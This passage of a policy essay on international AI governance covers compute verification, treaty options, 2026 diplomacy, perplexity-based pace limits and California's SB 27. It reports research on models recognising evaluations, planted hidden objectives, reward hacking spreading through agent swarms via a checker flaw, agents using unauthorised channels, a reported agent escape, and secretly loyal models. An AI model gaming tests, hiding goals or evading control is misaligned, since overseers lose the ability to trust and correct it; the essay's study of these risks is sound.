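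A site with 10,000 chips, which satellites can mostly detect, could reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. A site with 2,900 chips would be much harder to see and could reach the same total in 100 days, so satellites alone can't enforce a limit of 10²⁵. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But a state that deliberately conceals its sites could also hide larger ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

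Inspectors admitted to a declared site can install cameras, measure power use and rerun part of a training job to see whether it matches the developer's records. They can also use software to tell AI training from other work. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites tests in which such software was 95% accurate, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Even when operators disguise nothing, false alarms could far outnumber correct detections. If a data centre runs 10,000 jobs, ten of them forbidden, and the software misjudges 5% of each kind, it would flag about 500 permitted jobs along with nine or ten forbidden ones.

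Secrecy is the greater difficulty. The same building may hold a developer's best algorithms, a bank's records and military work. Even a government that is complying with the agreement may refuse to let a rival's inspectors in, because they might learn other secrets.

### Chips that report their own use

In principle, a chip could prove how much computing it has done without revealing anything else. Designers could add small circuits that count operations, or that stop the chip when its licence runs out. In one design Ansari describes, 10,000 such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100 chip.

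These mechanisms are the least ready. H100s already have counters that track their operations, but engineers built these for debugging, and an owner who controls the chip's basic software could tamper with them. Nobody has a working prototype of a secure version. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. Counting from the paper's publication in April 2026, they would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Older chips without secure counters would still work, so inspectors would have to find them or wait for them to wear out.

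A government that owns a chip can take it apart, so Ansari recommends hardware that shows signs of tampering rather than hardware that nobody can break into. Inspectors would still have to visit to check for those signs.

### Time to respond

Detecting a breach matters only if other states can still do something about it. They could cut off the violator's supply of chips, impose sanctions or resume their own development.

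Gan models how long two countries can sustain a mutual pause, in which both stop developing more capable models but keep adding chips. If the follower cheats at the start, it needs 12 months to catch the leader. After two years, it has so many more chips that it needs only 5.7 months. As the leader's time to respond shrinks, both countries must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating, until monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

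These dates depend on assumptions that nobody can verify, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. A government that thinks the danger is much smaller would see less benefit in a pause. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that negotiators should limit the growth of chip stocks as well as training. Gan also finds that closer rivals have less time to respond to a breach. A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. American export controls therefore slow China down and would also give the United States more time to notice a breach and respond.

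States also need a legal way to withdraw from an agreement, or they may refuse to join. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites as an example the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, which lasted 15 years and let either side withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Six months may be too short for AI, because the best closed models are about six months ahead of open-weight ones.

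### Standards, inspectors or a halt

Under the most modest proposals, countries would agree on how to test models and report incidents, and each government would handle its own enforcement. Developers could then run one set of tests for several countries, and regulators could compare the results. But shared standards would mostly bind countries that already wanted careful rules, and they give no protection from a government that ignores them or a developer that works in secret.

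Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. It would begin with joint testing of models, then monitor national regulation and eventually inspect data centres. A separate agreement would let only countries with certified regulation import advanced chips. This would give most countries a strong reason to join, since they can't make such chips themselves.

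The incentive is weakest for the countries that matter most. The United States designs the leading chips, and China is building its own industry to avoid depending on them. The agency's inspectors would also have no measurement that experts everywhere accept for whether an AI model is dangerous. By contrast, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors could measure radiation from warheads to tell a Soviet missile banned by a 1987 treaty from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. The agency could count chips and operations, but governments would still argue about what the results meant.

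Scher and colleagues would go much further and stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their draft treaty bans large training runs and requires monitoring of clusters with more than 16 H100s. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This avoids having to judge whether a particular model is safe, and it does not depend on counters that nobody has built.

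The treaty's weakness is the falling cost of training. To keep dangerous models out of reach, states would have to search for ever smaller groups of chips or restrict the research that makes training cheaper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with research limits, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations. A halt lasting decades would therefore require surveillance of researchers as well as data centres. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone may accept this surveillance, but governments that doubt the danger will not. The treaty would be of little use without both the United States and China.

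### Diplomacy in late 2026

No government has put a treaty of this kind to a vote. The most active diplomacy is British. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global agreement on AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he gave it a name, the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

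- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

On the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

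So far the Compact is closest to the shared-standards approach. The announcement mentions no limit on training, no right to inspect another country's data centres and no penalty for a breach. Burnham has offered other countries the institute's help in testing models, which gives smaller states some reason to take part. But Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks America's influence over the industry, the EU's market power and China's economic weight. Britain's best precedent is the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China signed a declaration on AI safety that was also non-binding.

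The US government opposes binding international rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A year later, he and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, hosted G20 ministers in North Carolina. Lutnick said all 20 members had agreed to the resulting statement, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) calls on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty", while allowing for international discussions. The news site MeriTalk reports that the ministers also favour existing rules for each sector over new requirements. Burnham will therefore be asking the same governments to go further than they did in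 September.

The US government is more willing to constrain other countries by restricting chip exports. Senate Democrats were pressing President Trump over those exports when he met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of them would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

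In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called for AI to remain under human control, which is also Burnham's central principle. It also supported a role for the United Nations and more help for developing countries. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China wants to base in Shanghai. Neither proposal includes limits on training or a system of inspections. In the 2023 initiative, China also objected to countries using technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain, clearly referring to American export controls. That makes it hard to persuade China to accept Belfield's bargain, because it would make access to chips a reward for accepting inspection.

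## Risks that remain when every developer complies

Even if the United States and China agreed on strict rules and every developer obeyed them, AI could still cause severe harm. A law can't make a company use a safeguard that nobody has invented. Companies that each obey the law can also together cause damage that none would cause alone, and AI may soon speed up research so much that new rules arrive too late.

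### What a passed test shows

A test samples a model's behaviour. If a model completes 3,000 independent test tasks without doing anything dangerous, testers can be 95% confident that it acts dangerously in fewer than about one in 1,000 such tasks. But a popular model may carry out a million tasks a day, and a failure rate of one in 1,000 would then mean 1,000 dangerous acts a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, testers would need about three billion tasks without a failure.

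This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real conversations, using 1,000 examples from 61 sources. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

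Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if unsafe models can recognise the test and behave well until it is over. Suppose safe models always pass a certain test, and experts think a new model has a 20% chance of being unsafe. If only one in ten unsafe models passes, a pass lowers the chance that the new model is unsafe to about 2%. If nine in ten pass because they recognise the test, a pass lowers that chance only to about 18%.

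Experts have not agreed on any method for showing that a highly capable system will stay under human control. Testers can make their tests more realistic, but they can't safely give a model a real chance to escape control to see whether it would. They have to test weaker models, or restrict what the model can do, and hope that the results also hold for more capable or less restricted models. Developers "cannot yet guarantee" that AI agents will always behave as intended, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, has shifted its focus from fully understanding them to work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

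### What safety research would have to supply

A legislature could still pass a law that forbids developers to train such a system until they prove it controllable. Since nobody could supply the proof, the law would work as a ban. If the regulator accepted weak evidence instead, the law would produce symbolic compliance. A building code can demand that a bridge carry a certain load because engineers know how to calculate the load and how to build the bridge. Before AI law could set a comparable standard, researchers would have to supply:

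- a definition of control precise enough for two competent evaluators to reach the same verdict on the same model;
- a test that works even when the model recognises it, perhaps by examining the model's internal activity;
- an error rate for that test, measured on models with known flaws;
- a way to build a useful model that passes.

Researchers have begun to measure how well tests find known flaws. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the goal was. Three teams found it. The fourth failed, and it could only use the model as a customer would, without access to its weights or training data. The result supports giving evaluators that access, but one planted goal in one model is far too little evidence to establish an error rate. Flaws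 that arise by accident may also be harder to find than planted ones.

Legislators can write laws that become stricter as research on evaluating AI models advances. The EU's AI Act already does this by requiring "state of the art" evaluations, so a provider that relies on an outdated test may break the law even though the law's wording hasn't changed. But when the best available test is inadequate, a provider can use it, comply fully and still release a dangerous model. Governments can help by paying for the research, which companies may neglect if it doesn't improve their products.

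### Cheating that spreads between agents

Developers usually test one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in large groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how agents influence one another. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without doing it properly. Vaid used six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, and registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

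Agents can learn to cheat from each other even if their developer tested each one alone and honestly reported that it almost never cheats. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. Almost as many cheated when the teammate's attempt failed, perhaps because they had still learned the trick. The cheating also carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

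Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on mathematical problems and told them not to cheat, but 14% did, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. After the group had solved 37 problems honestly, one agent found a flaw in the automatic checker. The cheat spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved. The technology site tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents resisted by checking the fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

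Agents' influence on one another is harder to judge outside experiments. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the OpenAI agents that used unauthorised message boards probably found them only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may therefore have encouraged agents that would have misbehaved anyway. Vaid's experiments are more convincing evidence of influence because they started with agents that rarely cheated alone.

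A safety law could require developers to test groups of their own agents and check whether one agent's bad behavior spreads to the rest. Groups that mix agents from different companies would be much harder to cover. With 50 agent products on the market, there would be 1,225 possible pairs, and no developer would be responsible for any of them.

Pricing software can cause harm when competing companies use it, even if each company's software works as intended. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) inferred from price patterns which German petrol stations had adopted such software. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. A regulator that examined either station's software alone might have found nothing wrong.

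The most promising rules for such cases apply to the systems through which agents interact. In May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then mostly recovered, partly because automated trading programs reacted to one another. Regulators responded by requiring exchanges to pause trading in any share whose price moves too fast. These pauses work no matter who wrote the programs. Payment networks, software registries and online marketplaces could use similar pauses, but somebody has to decide in advance what counts as moving too fast.

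### Concentration of power

A developer could follow every safety rule and still use its models to gain enormous power, or sell them to a government that does. According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts concentration of power among the systemic risks of AI. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by replacing them, and that someone could secretly train a widely used model to be loyal to one person.

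Safety rules for developers can address part of the risk that AI will concentrate power in a few hands. An auditor could search a model for hidden loyalties, and a law could require military AI to refuse illegal orders. But safety rules do not limit how much of an economy one company may control, or which powers a president may hand to machines. Those limits come from competition law and constitutional law, which courts and legislatures must be strong enough to enforce.

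Measures that reduce other risks can increase the risk of concentrated power. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos kept the model from criminals, but it also gave about 200 organisations an ability that nobody else had. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal from November 2026, says commercial competition helps prevent concentrated power. But competition also gives developers a reason to skip safeguards. A regulator that lets a few companies cooperate on safety therefore has to make sure they don't also divide up the market.

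### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control gradually, even if nobody stages a coup and AI systems follow instructions. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want.

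A general strike would be a disaster for a government that got half its revenue from taxes on wages. If that share fell to a tenth and taxes on AI companies made up the difference, the government could survive a strike more easily, but offending the companies would be very risky. The companies could use their influence to obtain laws that let AI take over still more work. Anyone who tried to slow the process would be at a disadvantage, because a company that kept people in charge of every decision would be slower and more expensive than its rivals.

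Each step could be legal, profitable and popular. No model would have to deceive anyone, so no developer would have an incident to report.

One objection is that people's political influence does not depend entirely on their economic usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies fear losing their votes. Norway has earned vast sums from oil since the 1970s and remained a democracy. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, people could also use them to scrutinise laws and defend their interests.

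These examples show that good institutions can survive when a state depends less on its people's work. They are weaker evidence about a world in which hardly anyone's work is needed, because pensioners have working relatives and Norway still needs nurses and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism, but nobody has measured how likely it is or how fast it would happen.

Rules for frontier developers could at least help governments notice if people are losing influence to AI. Developers know which decisions their customers hand to AI, and a law could require them to publish totals by industry. Preserving that influence would take other laws, on taxes, ownership and the right to have a person make certain decisions. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but an official who has to approve 500 AI recommendations a day has little influence over them.

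### When research outruns the law

All these remedies take years to design. Developers are trying to automate AI research, and if they succeed, each model could help build a better one. If AI made research four times as fast, a law that took 18 months to pass and enforce would arrive after as much progress as used to take six years.

*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives its writers' forecasts of when AI will surpass the best human AI researchers. One thinks this is as likely as not to happen by May 2027, and the others give dates later that year. The paper comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants to slow AI development. If these forecasts are right, Illinois's first audits in 2028 will come too late to affect the models that matter most.

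### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. They argued that an AI vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" even if it is perfectly aligned, meaning that it shares its makers' aims (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

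The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It is therefore a possible voluntary commitment, with the same weakness as Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause. Developers have slowed down a little on their own. According to Constantin, OpenAI said it suspended training and testing of its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Anthropic postponed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

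A limit needs a measure, and a week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, in this case after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of data. Each time the model predicts the next piece of text, it gives the correct piece some probability *p*. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

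OpenAI tests its models on private code not seen in training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, therefore fell from 2.7 to 2.1. The typical probability models gave the correct next piece of code rose from 37% to 47%, so a seemingly small improvement in prediction came with a large gain in ability.

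Unlike a limit on training computation, a limit on perplexity would also cover developers that reached the same performance with less computing. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an early response that praised a perplexity limit for this reason.

### Kaplan's criticism of the yardstick

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. Each company tests its models on its own code, so scores aren't comparable between companies. More importantly, pretraining loss doesn't measure anything a model learns later through reinforcement learning.

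A limit based on a model's loss can miss gains in ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general index of ability, and the later o3 scored 149 with roughly the same loss (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Kaplan warned that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, and it may learn to cheat whenever cheating earns a reward.

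Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models, ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as ability at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, a year's progress would take about 23 months under the limit. It could take less time, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would work harder on everything else.

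A company could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to the first Z in the test text, making its loss infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think such a party could easily create a shared test for all developers, which would solve the problem of private code.

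### California's SB 27

A bill in California would turn limits on pace into regulation. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Its main limits would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. From April 2027, the bill would restrict them in two ways:

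- A compute cap would limit the share of their computing that they may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
- A deployment lag would make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. Meanwhile, they could still test the model, sell it to customers and use it for safety work.

The bill does not yet specify the share or the length of the wait. From July 2027, California's emergency office could also limit the rate of progress in other ways, or require developers to spend a minimum share of their computing on safety. Developers would have to report every month how they divide their computing among research, serving customers and reducing risk, according to Newsweek.

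The compute cap would cut a developer's research computing immediately but would not stop it from growing afterwards. If Marlow, the hypothetical developer, used 60% of its computing for research and the cap were 30%, its research computing would halve. But if Marlow doubled its stock of chips every year, its research computing would return to the old amount a year later, so the cap would set Marlow back by about one year.

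The deployment lag would matter most once AI could do the research itself. If each model took one month to build its successor, there would be twelve generations in a year. With a three-month lag, each generation would take four months, so there would be only three a year. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would still allow about eight.

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and advised one of its sponsors, but they found several ways around it. Both limits apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was below that threshold and matched xAI's much larger Grok 4, so a developer might do its research with small new models and hardly slow down. A developer could also let a start-up do research with the developer's newest model, then buy the results. Each developer could choose how to measure its computing, and independent checks of the monthly figures would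 begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect.

The attorney general could seek fines of up to $1 million or an unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for each day of a violation. At $1 million a day, the fines would take 100 days to cancel a gain of $100 million.

The start date may be the hardest part to achieve. California laws normally take effect in the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to make them urgent. Even Lifland and colleagues think a year's delay would be an optimistic result. Other state senators want to go further, with a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

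### The case against limits on pace

Slowing AI development would also delay its benefits, including new medicines and better defences against cyberattacks. Suppose a one-year delay led to 500,000 deaths that new treatments would have prevented, but made a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people less likely. The delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than one in 16,000. People who take extinction seriously find this reasoning persuasive. Critics reply that it could justify almost any restriction, because nobody can measure such a small change in probability. They can also point out that the delay would save nobody unless researchers used the time to make AI safer.

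Supporters of limits have partial answers to this last point. OpenAI would tie its first limit to people's ability to monitor what models do, and SB 27 would let officials require spending on safety. But monitoring can't be a condition for lifting a limit until experts agree on how much monitoring is enough. A temporary limit could therefore last far longer than intended, or end when companies lose patience.

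Companies may also keep inventing better training methods that a limit forbids them to use. They could then make a sudden leap when the limit ends, or a thief could sell the methods to a rival. Larsen and colleagues reply that such a leap makes a limit harmful only if the extra danger outweighs the benefit of the time gained. Governments could reduce the danger by lifting limits gradually, though an election or a court ruling could still remove them all at once.

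SB 27 would also give unusual power over an industry to a state emergency office that has little experience judging AI research. If officials set the cap too low, they could stop harmless work, and if they set it too high, companies would pay for monthly reports that slowed nothing. Mowshowitz supports the bill but would have opposed something like it a year earlier, because he feared officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks AI may be less than a year from improving itself. Someone who expects self-improvement to take a decade has little reason to accept the same risk.

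A long slowdown in one country also lets foreign competitors catch up. SB 27 would bind the leading American companies but not Moonshot, unless Moonshot also spent more than $1 billion a year and California could enforce the law against it. A delay long enough for researchers to solve the problem of control would probably need an international agreement.
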